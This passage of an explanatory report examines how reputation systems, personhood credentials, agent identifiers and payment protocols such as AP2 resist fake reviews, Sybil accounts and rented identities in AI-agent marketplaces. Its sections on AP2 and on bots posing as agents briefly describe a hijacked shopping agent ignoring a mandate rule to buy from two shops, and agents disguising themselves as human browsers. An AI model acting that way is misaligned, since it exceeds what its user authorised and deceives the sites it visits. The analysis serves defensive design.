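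The accuracy figures come from a small and unusual group of buyers. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 paid anyone in the 30 days after the test date, and only 813 paid an established provider for the first time. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but they don't describe removing payments between different wallets with the same owner. Some of the 813 could be wallets that follow an operator's script, whose next choice is weak evidence of what an independent customer would want. The figures also measure only how well the buyer's choice of provider was predicted, not whether the service was good.

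It is also unclear how many buyers the method could serve. Anduin needs customers who use several providers, but Ling and colleagues found that a typical pair of the 40 leading recipients on Base had no payers in common.

### Reserving capacity for each payment

Anduin recommends providers but doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose to one. *AgentValve* limits that loss by running a version of Bazaar's holds in a smart contract, so no marketplace has to operate it. The paying agent finds paths through the trust network and submits them with the payment. The contract checks that every link on the paths has enough free capacity, reserves that capacity and passes on the money, all in one step. The blockchain processes payments in order, so two payments can't use the same capacity at once.

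At any moment, the most that honest agents can lose to attackers equals the total capacity of the links from honest agents to attackers. To test this, the designers built a network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions, treated five parts of it in turn as hostile, and added up to 10,000 Sybil identities behind each. The possible loss stayed the same, which follows directly from the design because the added identities had no links to honest agents. Under two rules that based trust in providers on the number or value of their positive reports, it grew 10,000-fold. The test confirms that the software matches the proof, but it doesn't show how many links from honest agents real attackers would obtain.

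Links in AgentValve have a direction. If Priya praises a purchase from Dana, the contract increases the amount for which Priya trusts Dana, but not the amount for which Dana trusts Priya. In Bazaar, the link works both ways, so a fraudster could buy $3,000 worth of goods from honest sellers, resell them, and use the links from those purchases to steal $3,000 as a seller.

The direction of links also limits sabotage. A hostile buyer can destroy capacity along a route by paying through honest agents and then complaining, but only after having paid and praised honest agents. The contract limits the length of each path, and with a limit of six links, every $100 that attackers have paid to honest agents can destroy at most $500 of capacity between honest agents. The $100 is a gross amount, so an attacker who gets a refund does the same damage for less. A buyer can also tie up a route without complaining,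 by paying, staying silent until the deadline and then paying again.

The network has to be dense for payments to get through. On the Ethereum data, the designers tried 100 payments of up to about $12. Every buyer had a path to the seller, but for 44 of the payments the network couldn't carry the full amount. Under the loosest limits on path length and number of paths, the contract accepted 50 of the 100. On artificial networks with six links per account, it accepted nearly all payments if it allowed paths of ten links and at least two paths per payment.

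### When a trusted seller cheats

A limit on losses doesn't prevent cheating by someone who has earned trust. If Dana sells 100 lamps to satisfied customers in Bazaar, she earns $1,200 in profit and links worth $3,000. She can then take up to $3,000 in orders and send nothing. Under Bazaar, the eBay fraudster who stole $717,000 through 260 accounts would first have needed $717,000 of successful trade with honest users. That would probably have deterred the fraud, but a patient seller could still find it worthwhile to build a real business and then use its reputation to cheat buyers.

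AgentValve's limit applies at any one moment, so losses can add up over time. New praise creates new capacity, and a dishonest provider can use it and then gain more. If customers don't notice a bad service before the deadline, the contract treats their silence as neutral and restores the capacity, so the provider can cheat again. For example, an agent that buys a data file may not find out for weeks that some of the figures are wrong.

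Anduin is the most exposed to a provider that takes payment and delivers nothing, because it has no feedback and the payment counts in the provider's favour anyway. Anduin's proof also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider. If fifty customers each pay a provider once and never return, their payments still count in its favour until they fall outside the 90-day window. Ramji and colleagues tried counting the separate days on which a buyer paid a provider, which gives less weight to customers who don't come back. This predicted buyers' choices better than any other weighting, ranking the next choice first 25.5% of the time. However, an attacker can get the same weight as a loyal customer by using software to make one small payment a day.

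### When a trusted provider is compromised

Anduin's proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers. Suppose an attacker takes over P, which the buyer has paid $4. False customers can then pay P as much as they like, because the money goes back to the attacker. Under the summed and amplified ratings, each false customer who pays $4 to P and $4 to Q adds 4 to Q's rating and costs the attacker two network fees. A hundred of them would give Q a rating of 400 for about $3.40, or for nothing if a facilitator covers the fees. Under maximum flow, the rating would stay at 4.

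The attacker could get this position without breaking into anything, by honestly running a cheap, useful service, such as a currency converter, and waiting for agents to pay for it. It could then use false customers of that service to recommend a second provider. The two ratings that predict well therefore rely on an assumption that an attacker with a real business can violate, and the rating that withstands the attack predicts poorly.

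In Bazaar, someone who steals a trusted user's password can use up that user's links, but the loss can't exceed the links' value. AgentValve's limit also holds if one counts the compromised agent as an attacker. But a popular agent may hold a large share of the network's trust, so compromising one could suddenly raise the limit.

### Newcomers

All three systems rate a stranger with no links at zero, which is harsher than the discount of about 8% that eBay buyers demanded from unknown postcard sellers. In Bazaar, real friends can vouch for a newcomer by creating links, and they lose capacity if the newcomer cheats. Newcomers can also deposit money with the marketplace, which gives them links of the same value to random users. They get the deposit back when they give up the links, unless they have used them to cheat.

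AgentValve charges new providers a fee that they can't recover. A provider that pays $10 gets $10 of capacity from an account called a TrustRoot, which the designers assume to be honest. An attacker that creates a thousand identities therefore gets only as much capacity as it pays for. But someone has to choose the TrustRoots and decide how much capacity each can grant, so the system still relies on a central choice of whom to trust. In Anduin, new buyers start from a curated list, and the system can't rate a new provider for a buyer until another customer of one of the buyer's known providers has paid the new provider.

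### Security in a market of one-cent payments

Small payments make it easier for a newcomer to take part. A provider with $10 of capacity can have a thousand one-cent payments outstanding, and AgentValve frees that capacity as customers report that they are satisfied.

The cost of checking each payment is a bigger obstacle. Admitting the simplest payment through AgentValve costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, several times the median x402 payment. Posting a rating costs about a twentieth as much on Base, and at that ratio the check would cost about 0.2 to 1 cent there. An agent could also buy credit in larger amounts and use it for many small requests, but it would risk losing more if the provider cheats. Anduin adds no cost to the payment itself because it works from existing records.

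Small payments also make reputation cheaper to buy. Anduin ties the cost of an attack to what buyers spend, which is little in a market of one-cent payments. $8,259 may be too much for an attacker who only wants to collect those payments. But a malicious provider might want the private data that agents send with their requests, or access to their operators' computers, which the attackers behind the fake GitHub repositories sought. A single company's data could be worth more to an attacker than everything the 813 buyers spent.

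## Proof of personhood: one credential per person

Trust networks rate a newcomer with no links at zero, partly because the newcomer could be a cheat using a new name. A marketplace that could limit each person to one account would have less reason to distrust strangers. Friedman and Resnick designed their one-per-person certificates in 2001 to enforce this limit. The modern form is the personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has received only one such proof from that issuer.

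### The sealed envelope

Friedman and Resnick imagine an intermediary that gives each person at most one certificate for each "arena", which could be a support group, a game site or Dana's marketplace. People can still join without a certificate, but others then suspect them of having cheated before under another name, so in the model everyone chooses to use one.

The intermediary has to know who is asking without learning which name they will use. Friedman and Resnick explain how this can work using a paper analogy. Suppose Priya, a customer, types a new name on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. She signs the envelope with her real signature. The intermediary checks that she hasn't asked before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. Priya now has a signed letter with a name on it that the intermediary has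 never seen.

Software does the same with a blind signature. As an example with small numbers, suppose the intermediary publishes 3 and 33 and keeps 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power and dividing by 33 again, which leaves the original number as the remainder.

Priya's new name is 5. To disguise it, she picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40. Dividing 40 by 33 leaves a remainder of 7, so she sends 7. The intermediary's signature on 7 is 28. Priya divides 28 by 2 to get 14, a valid signature on 5 because 14³ is 2,744, and dividing that by 33 leaves 5. The intermediary has seen only 7 and 28. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret number.

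The intermediary could still guess who is behind a name from the timing. If Priya asks for a certificate at noon and a new name appears at five past, the name is probably hers. Friedman and Resnick suggest that people wait a random length of time before using their certificates.

They also discuss how wide an arena should be. If a whole auction site is one arena, a cheat's bad record follows them across the site. But someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys may not want to use the same name for both.

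### One enrolment for every site

In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, Priya needs a new certificate for each arena. With a modern credential, she enrols once and her phone produces a different name for each site:

1. Priya gives the issuer evidence of who she is, such as a passport or an iris scan.
2. The issuer compares the evidence with its record of everyone it has already enrolled, and turns her away if she is there.
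3. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones.
4. When she joins Dana's marketplace, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The statement is that she holds the secret key to one of the public keys on the list.
5. Her phone also computes a tag, known as a nullifier, from her secret key and the marketplace's name, and proves that it did so correctly. The marketplace stores the tag.

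If Priya tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same tag, so the marketplace can refuse. Her tag is different at another site, and nobody can derive a key from a tag, so two sites can't use their tags to find out that they share a customer. The issuer can't track her either, because the proof doesn't show which key on the list is hers.

A marketplace could also build the tag from the name of a product. Priya would then have one vote per product, and nobody could connect her lamp review with her other reviews. But the marketplace would lose its best evidence against review sellers. He and colleagues caught cheating sellers on Amazon mainly because the same people had reviewed many of their products, and separate tags would hide that overlap. A single tag for the whole marketplace keeps the evidence but links everything Priya reviews there.

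### The case for credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for a proof-of-personhood system. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential and limit theft and transfer, for example with short expiry dates. The system must also prevent anyone from tracing how a holder uses the credential, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

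"Personhood Credentials" bases its argument on the fact that AI systems in 2024 couldn't pass as people in the physical world or break strong encryption. It considers puzzles, payments and phone numbers inadequate checks, and objects that photos of identity cards compromise privacy and can be forged. A credential doesn't depend on telling human writing from machine writing, so it also limits accounts that vote without writing anything.

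The paper argues for trying credentials but contains no measurements of how much deception they prevent. Adler and Hitzig were then at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World, the largest project of this kind. They say they don't endorse World or any other system.

They also don't expect credentials to keep AI off a site, since a holder can open an account and hand it to an AI agent. They want to limit how many accounts one person can run. They recommend having several issuers, so nobody has to rely on just one, and accept that a person could then hold a few credentials. That is a real weakness for reviews. If a marketplace accepts three issuers, Dana and two friends could hold nine credentials, enough to raise her lamp's rating to 4.5 stars. To prevent this, issuers that check the same identity card could compare records, or a marketplace could choose issuers that serve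 different populations, such as the residents of two states.

### Telling people apart

An issuer has to establish that a newcomer isn't already enrolled. The sizes in the table come from Adler and colleagues, except Idena's, which comes from *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024).

| Method | Example | What a person needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | British Columbia's Person Credential | An accepted document | People without papers, forged papers |
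| Biometrics | World ID, 6 million sign-ups by July 2024 | A visit to a scanner | Sale of accounts, leaks |
| Vouching | Proof of Humanity, about 17,000 members in 2022 | A member willing to vouch | One person known in several circles |
| Simultaneous tests | Idena, 15,778 accounts at its peak in 2022 | A few minutes every one to three weeks | Paid test-takers |

Documents are the cheapest method for people who already have them. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, which is much harder to fake than a photo of a card. The issuer can record which passport numbers people have used without linking them to specific credentials. A person with two passports may still get two credentials unless the issuer checks for this.

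Digital wallets could make documents easier to use. An EU law adopted in 2024 requires member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet by about the end of 2026, and Adler and colleagues count these wallets among the projects with similar aims. But a wallet designed to show who someone is doesn't automatically work as a personhood credential. If it shows every site the same key, the sites can use the key to track the wallet's owner.

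Biometric systems compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so their error rate has to be tiny. If the scanner wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a newcomer to a system with 6 million members can expect about six false matches. To turn away fewer than one honest newcomer in 1,000, the scanner would have to make a false match less than once in 6 billion comparisons, or less than once in a trillion if the system had a billion members.

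World uses a device called the Orb, which photographs a person's face and irises. Ohlhaver and colleagues quote World's white paper as saying that determined attackers may fool or compromise an Orb. A compromised Orb might enrol people who don't exist. A leak of iris data is also more serious than a leak of passwords, because people can't change their irises.

World's reach has grown, but users still need an Orb, a hardware device, to prove they are human, according to *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (EconoTimes, 2026). In September 2026, World also released free software for making zero-knowledge proofs on phones, according to *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026).

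World has recently sought business customers. In October it made a tool for identifying real people on Zoom calls generally available to companies, as Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*. Its new tools for banks include a check for AI agents, according to Singal (2026) in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, but World named no bank as a customer. It raised $52.5 million in July, a month after its parent company told staff about layoffs. The money is meant for reaching organisations, consumers and AI agents, according to PYMNTS (2026) in *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*.

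Vouching doesn't require documents or scans. In Proof of Humanity, a newcomer submits a video and a deposit, and an existing member vouches for them. Other members have several days to challenge the application, and a successful challenger takes the deposit. Vouching can show that a person exists, but it is weaker at showing that they haven't enrolled before, since someone with separate groups of friends might get a credential through each. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta adds that vouching may shut out newcomers, dissidents and isolated people.

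Simultaneous events rely on nobody being able to be in two places at once, much as Douceur required everyone to take a test at the same moment. In a "pseudonym party", people gather in a hall, the organisers close the entrances at a set time, and each person gets one credential on the way out. Several towns can hold parties at the same hour. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) discusses these parties as an alternative to identity checks, which leave people open to exclusion, theft and coercion. But everyone has to travel to a party, and anyone who is ill or at work misses out. Idena holds its simultaneous events online instead.

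### Rented people on Idena

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, promised every verified person an equal vote and an equal income in its own currency. Every one to three weeks, all members took a test at the same time, with two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a series of photos that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Ohlhaver and colleagues collected anecdotes of a few quick people managing two accounts, and very rarely three, but report that no bots got through up to May 2022. AI agents have since learned to solve many kinds of image puzzle, so the same test would probably be weaker now.

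Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings, and withdrawing the locked money destroyed the account. A seller could still withdraw that money after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing. The buyer would also need somebody to pass the next test.

Operators instead paid recruits in local currency to take the tests, and kept the secret keys that controlled the accounts. Some gave recruits modified software that hid the keys from them. One Russian operator told Idena's team about more than 500 people willing to take part, and an Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the income, and three of them controlled 19% of accounts.

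Leading up to the crisis, an account earned between $2 and $14 per test, for about half an hour of work. Ohlhaver and colleagues put median hourly earnings at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so half an hour at those rates would have cost an operator between $0.36 and $1.09. They don't know what operators actually paid recruits. A video frame from a pool operator in Egypt shows children taking part.

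The 40% figure is inferred from payment records. In each of the 31 largest pools, accounts acted in unison and sent their money to the same place. Some operators claimed that members had knowingly hired them to handle the technical work, and this may be true in some cases. Ohlhaver and colleagues think it unlikely on a large scale because they found no advertising for such services and almost no complaints from members. The true share could also be higher, since they didn't examine 84 other large pools. Nikulin founded Idena and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure, though the paper also helps justify the redesign that followed.

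Friedman and Resnick foresaw that someone might collect certificates through other people's identities, but they expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. On Idena, it evidently took little money to overcome that reluctance, perhaps because an account there had little use beyond earning money. People would probably charge more for a credential that also gave access to their bank account and pension. Adler and colleagues similarly argue that someone with only one credential has more to lose by selling it.

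But the privacy protections work against this. If Priya's tag is different at every site, she can sell her vote at Dana's marketplace without risking her standing anywhere else. She can even keep the credential and sell only the password to an account she opened with it.

World has faced the simpler problem of outright sales. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite sellers on Chinese social media who offered verified accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya in 2023, and an allegation that the price was once $30. They argue that open sales are a sign of missing protections, and that renting follows once a system stops sales. World's tool for Zoom makes a sold account harder to use by comparing the Orb's photo with a live selfie and the video feed. A successful check lasts 24 hours by default, or up to 30 days if the employer chooses. A marketplace could ask for a selfie with every review. The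 buyer of an account would then need its original holder each time, which is the arrangement Idena's operators adopted.

### What a bought vote costs Dana

Suppose Dana's marketplace counts reports only from people with a credential but doesn't require them to have bought anything. She still needs eight surviving five-star reports to reach 4.5 stars and two a month to stay there. That rating brings her $30 to $54 a month in extra profit from human customers. She can no longer invent reviewers, so she has to pay real people for their reports.

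If people lend their credentials for a single report at $5 each, and the marketplace catches half of the reports, each survivor costs her $10. She could also go to a broker who has bought credentials outright for $30. The broker can use each credential for many sellers until the marketplace catches it and bans its holder for good. If the chance of being caught is p for each report, a credential produces (1 − p) / p surviving reports on average, so each one costs

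$30 × p / (1 − p)

| How Dana gets her reports | Cost per surviving report | First eight | Later reports, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone codes, no credential, half caught | $0.34–1.24 | $3–10 | under $3 |
| Credentials lent for $5 a report, half caught | $10 | $80 | $20 |
| Credentials bought for $30 and reused, half caught | $30 | $240 | $60 |
| Credentials bought for $30 and reused, a tenth caught | $3.33 | $27 | $7 |

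At $5 a vote, Dana earns back what she spent in two to eight months. The $30 credentials lose her money if the marketplace catches half of the reports, but if it catches only a tenth, she profits after about a month. So the protection depends on both the credential and the detector. With credentials, the broker has to find another person to replace a caught reviewer, who would otherwise return with a new phone number.

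If buying agents double her sales, as the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 suggested, she makes an extra $1,200 a month in profit and recovers the cost of any row in the table within the first month.

Credentials protect popular products best. Raising a product with 5,000 ratings from 4.0 to 4.5 stars takes 5,000 five-star reports that the marketplace doesn't remove. Verifying the accounts with phone codes could cost as little as $1,700, while paying credential holders $10 a report would cost $50,000. If the marketplace catches half of the reports, the seller has to recruit 10,000 people. But two of the seller's relatives could lower a small competitor's displayed rating for free by each leaving a one-star report.

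A credential shows that a reviewer is a unique person, but not that the reviewer is honest or has ever seen the lamp. The Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in Facebook groups were buying reviews from real people, usually for a refund and sometimes a commission averaging $6.24. One credential per person would have stopped those reviewers from using several accounts each, but sellers could still have bought their reviews. It also wouldn't help when fifty households' agents all misread the same specification sheet, since each agent represents a different real person.

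### People without a credential

Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. Biometrics reach more people, but DiResta, one of Adler's co-authors, notes that manual work can wear down fingerprints and that some people have no eyes or hands to scan. In India, failed checks in Aadhaar, the national identity system, have reportedly cut eligible people off from food rations.

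Excluding customers without credentials also makes ratings easier to manipulate. Suppose only a fifth of Dana's customers have a credential and the marketplace drops everyone else's reports. That leaves eight of her 40 honest reports, which average 4.1. Two false five-star reports would then raise her average to 4.28 and her displayed rating to 4.5, a rating that took eight false reports before. At $10 each, the two reports cost her $20, and she also needs fewer false reports to keep that rating. A marketplace that introduces credentials before most customers have them could therefore make its scores cheaper to corrupt, even though each false report costs more.

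Adler and colleagues suggest labelling verified accounts or letting users filter for them, which keeps everyone else's reports visible. Buyers who use the filter would still see a score based on few reports. Adler and colleagues also warn that people might dismiss anything from those without a credential, including those who avoid it for good reasons.

Limiting each person to one credential also makes mistaken bans more harmful. If the marketplace in the earlier detection example banned the writer of every review it removed, it would shut out up to 1,140 honest customers, who couldn't open new accounts as they can today. A marketplace that uses credentials would need a better appeals process, or a higher standard of proof before banning anyone.

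### The issuer's power

Unlinkable tags protect holders from some kinds of tracking, but Adler and colleagues point out that sites can still recognise people through their web browsers. A dishonest site could also trick users into uploading their identity documents by claiming their credentials need renewal. The privacy gain is even smaller on a marketplace, since a shop that posts Priya a lamp already has her name and address. The tags mainly keep the issuer and other sites from learning where she shops.

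Most of World's problems have come from its own biometric records. According to Torpey, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner decided in May 2024 that World was gathering more facial and iris data than it needed, and ordered an end to the scans there. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy regulator told it to stop operating. Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also blocked or suspended its work. Adler and colleagues note that some governments had lifted their restrictions by mid-2024.

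Authorities in Kenya and the Philippines concluded that World had made people's consent invalid by giving them its digital currency for enrolling. This makes it hard for World to use money to reach the scale it needs, and the currency had also fallen about 95% from its peak by October 2026. On privacy, World says that the Orb's images now stay on the user's phone and that anyone can inspect its code. Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, says users don't have to hand their photos to Altman or anyone else at the company.

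An issuer also decides who counts as a person. A hostile government could keep credentials from dissidents, and a company could refuse to serve sites it dislikes. Having several issuers gives people an alternative, but it also creates extra votes that Dana and her friends could use. Friedman and Resnick preferred a single intermediary for each arena, because competitors would have to share records of whom they had served. They suggested auctioning the role and auditing the winner regularly.

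Better cryptography doesn't remove the need for a trusted issuer. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) try to give these systems a rigorous foundation, but they still start from credentials that trusted authorities issue. An issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist and sell their votes, and the privacy that hides real holders would hide the false ones too. An auditor could compare the number of valid keys with the population the issuer serves, but if a tenth of a country had enrolled, the issuer could add thousands of false keys without making the total look odd.

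## Identifying AI agents and the people behind them

A personhood credential lets a marketplace count people, but people increasingly send software to shop and post for them. To count correctly, the marketplace has to connect each agent with whoever is behind it. An agent identifier is a checkable label that ties an AI agent to facts about it, such as its operator or its permissions. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each running instance of an AI system get its own identifier, roughly one per chat session. Their identifier combines a unique string with facts such as safety certificates or past incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

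### Four claims

Suppose Priya has a shopping agent. An identifier could support four claims about it, and they call for different evidence.

| Claim | Typical evidence | What Dana needs to make the claim for eight false customers |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity: this is the same agent as before | A signature from the same secret key | Eight free keys |
| Accountability: this operator answers for it | A link to a checked identity | One identity if the site counts agents, eight if it counts operators |
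| Authority: it may spend this much on this task | A permission signed by the user | Eight of her own signatures |
| Conduct: it has behaved well | Ratings or certificates | Praise from her other agents, or a careless certifier |

Continuity doesn't prevent Sybils because anyone can create another key. It can also make many copies look like one agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one agent running as hundreds of simultaneous copies, all presenting the same credential to inflate a count of participants. A site that counts keys would count one agent, while a site that counts sessions would count hundreds.

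Accountability is the only one of the four that can limit Sybils. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term identity binding for linking an agent to a legal identity, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. An intermediary could keep that identity private and reveal it only when someone has a good reason to ask, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The paper suggests that platforms may want identity binding to stop frauds like one against Spotify, in which a man generated music, streamed it from many fake accounts and collected millions of dollars.

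Besides binding agents to their operators, a marketplace has to count operators rather than agents and make it hard for one operator to appear as several. Suppose Dana replaces her eight invented customers with eight agents and truthfully registers herself as the operator of each. If the marketplace counts agents, she still gets eight reports. If it counts operators, she gets one, which the marketplace can discard because she is the seller. But if it accepts an email address as proof of who the operator is, she can use eight addresses to register as eight operators and get eight reports again.

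*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes a registry that records who owns each agent and charges a blockchain fee for every new agent identity. The fee alone would be a weak barrier, since a transaction on a cheap blockchain can cost less than a cent. The ownership record would be more useful, provided that sites counted owners rather than agent identities.

Authority protects Priya's money, but it doesn't show whether she is independent of the seller. Evidence of good conduct has all the weaknesses of other ratings, and certificates add the risk of a bad certifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't carry out the checks it advertised. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, perhaps because sites with something to hide had the most to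 gain from being certified.

### Tying agents to one person

World's AgentKit tool links AI agents to one verified person. Such a link can use the same tags that a credential produces for people. If Priya runs separate agents for household shopping, her office and presents, her phone can attach her tag for Dana's marketplace to all three. The marketplace can then let each agent place orders but accept only one review of the lamp from the three combined.

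South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, similarly suggest that websites that want to admit only people could also let in agents acting for verified people. Someone who can't or prefers not to use such a site directly could then still take part.

Tying agents to people could make credentials easier to rent. On Idena, operators needed their recruits to take a new test every few weeks, but someone who authorises a stranger's agent for a year could take the money and do nothing more. Short authorisations would force the renter to keep going back to the credential holder, but they would also interrupt honest users more often.

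Companies are harder to fit into such a scheme because a firm may run 500 purchasing agents that belong to no particular employee. A marketplace would then have to recognise the firm itself as the operator.

### One purchase, step by step

Technology and payment companies have published specifications for different parts of an agent's purchase. Suppose Priya asks her agent to buy a desk lamp for at most $40 by Friday, and it chooses Dana's.

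1. **Sign-in.** In the scheme of South and colleagues, Priya logs in to a service that vouches for her, such as Google, and registers her agent there. This produces one digital token about her and another about the agent. She then signs a delegation token, which refers to both and states what the agent may do and when its permission ends.
2. **Mandate.** Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed permissions called mandates. Under the current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, Priya signs two "open" mandates, one for what to buy and one for how to pay. She does this on a screen that has to run ordinary code without a language model, so that an AI system can't misdescribe what she is signing. The mandates name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
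3. **Visit.** The agent signs its request for Dana's page. In an example from Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, the signature covers the site's address and the page. It comes with a key identifier, an expiry time one hour later and a number that works only once, which stops an eavesdropper from reusing the request. The example follows Web Bot Auth, a standard for signed requests from software. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the same method, and the merchant's main task under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* is to check the signature.
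4. **Offer.** Dana's shop sends a signed offer of the lamp for $30. The agent signs two "closed" mandates that contain a fingerprint of the offer, a short code that would change if anyone altered a detail.
5. **Checks.** Dana's shop checks the signatures, confirms that the fingerprint matches its offer, and confirms that the lamp meets Priya's conditions on what to buy. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate, including the $40 limit, before it releases them. Dana's shop doesn't need to see that limit, so it can't use it to raise the price.
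6. **Receipts.** The shop returns a signed receipt for the order, and its payment processor returns one for the payment.

If Priya were at her screen, she could approve the $30 offer herself and would not need the open mandates.

If she tells her bank that she never ordered a lamp, the bank can recompute the fingerprint, check that the receipts match the mandates, and compare the order with her conditions. If everything matches, it has strong evidence that she authorised the purchase. If the price was $45, the bank can see from the records that someone accepted a payment above her limit. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, argues that such records are necessary because today's payment systems assume that a person is present at checkout. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is a way to give banks, card networks and shops the same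 evidence of what the customer approved.

AP2 leaves it to others to decide how to settle disputes and how long to keep records. The law provides part of the answer. South and colleagues explain that under the American law of agency, people can be bound by what their representative appears to have permission to do, even if they never gave that permission. A signed mandate would leave less room to argue about what the representative appeared to have permission to do. South and colleagues also cite a case in which a judge held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, although the airline had denied responsibility.

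The AP2 specification treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so its checks have to run in ordinary code. One rule still works only if the agent follows it. The agent must not present a new open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one, because otherwise it could make several purchases with one permission. A hijacked agent could ignore the rule and order from two shops at once, and the card company would then have to notice and refuse the second payment. The specification also doesn't cover an agent that hands its task to another agent.

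None of this protects Priya from false ratings. If her agent chose Dana's lamp because of eight invented reviews, every signature would be valid and the records would show a proper purchase. Dana could also sign mandates for eight agents of her own and have them buy her lamps, and those purchases would pass the same checks.

### Adoption

Agent payments are at an early stage. Lumar (2026), a website-testing company, rated AP2's adoption as "early pilots" on 28 July 2026 and found no verified case of another company using it for real sales. According to Google, version 0.2 introduced payments made while the user is absent. Google released this version when it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance in April (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The alliance also took on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and set up a working group on how agents should authenticate themselves.

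Visa's protocol dates from October 2025. The first version applies only to Visa's network, but the company says it is working with standards bodies and Coinbase so that the protocol can work alongside x402.

These are all industry efforts. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safety controls depend on. They also point out that no central authority governs agents on the open internet, so no single body can make everyone adopt a standard.

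### Bots posing as agents, and agents posing as people

Most websites still recognise an agent by the name it gives, which is plain text that any program can copy. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits in one week of October from software using the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. Attackers were using the agent's name while they tested stolen usernames and passwords.

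The figures come from Cequence, a security company that sells protection against such traffic. The impostor made about 1.5 times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week. Someone trying to manipulate a reputation system could use stolen logins to get old accounts with real purchase histories.

A signature requirement would have exposed these bots, because they didn't have the agent company's secret key. It would not have exposed the traffic in the second case Pogorelec describes. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, new automated traffic appeared on a phone company's websites. It grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The software identified itself as a normal desktop browser while it logged in, looked at bills and filled shopping carts with devices.

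A phone company received traffic disguised as customers using a particular browser. The disguise failed when a new version of that browser came out. The company's customers took about two weeks to update, while this traffic switched almost completely within 48 hours, as one would expect if a single operator had updated all its machines. More than 270,000 transactions looked automated but harmless, so the company let the traffic continue and monitored it.

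Signatures can therefore show that a visitor is a particular agent, but a visitor without one could be a person or a disguised agent. Dana's eight invented customers would arrive without a signature and look like people. Signatures would affect them only if a site restricted what unsigned visitors can do.

Cequence recommends judging visitors by their behaviour and saving extra checks for sensitive actions, such as payments and changes to account details. At one consumer brand, 82% of 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts looked too ordinary for conventional bot detection and could be identified only by their behaviour. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products, so the extra checks would not affect most of these visits. A marketplace could also treat posting a review as a sensitive action.

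### What marketplaces allow

eBay bans agents that lack its permission. Its user agreement already prohibited robots and scrapers, and Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, compares the old wording with the clause in force since 20 February 2026. The new text adds "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders without human review. eBay's robots.txt, a file that asks named bots to stay away from a site, also lists companies such as Perplexity, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*.

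eBay has enforced the clause selectively. Apetrei (2026) reports in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* that Meta's agent Muse could browse eBay for months after the rule took effect, then lost access in November. eBay's spokesperson said this was not a blanket ban. eBay permits AI search and some agent-assisted navigation, blocks unauthorised scraping, and is talking to possible partners. On 12 November, Muse still had inconsistent access and sometimes sent users to other sites that copied eBay's listings.

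Platforms can also mistake a seller's agent for an intruder. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, let an AI assistant called Instinct list more than 20 items on his eBay account. eBay concluded that someone had broken into the account, removed the listings, reset his password and locked him out. Verifiable proof that Wennerberg had authorized the agent could have shown eBay that nobody had stolen the account, though the agent would still have needed eBay's permission.

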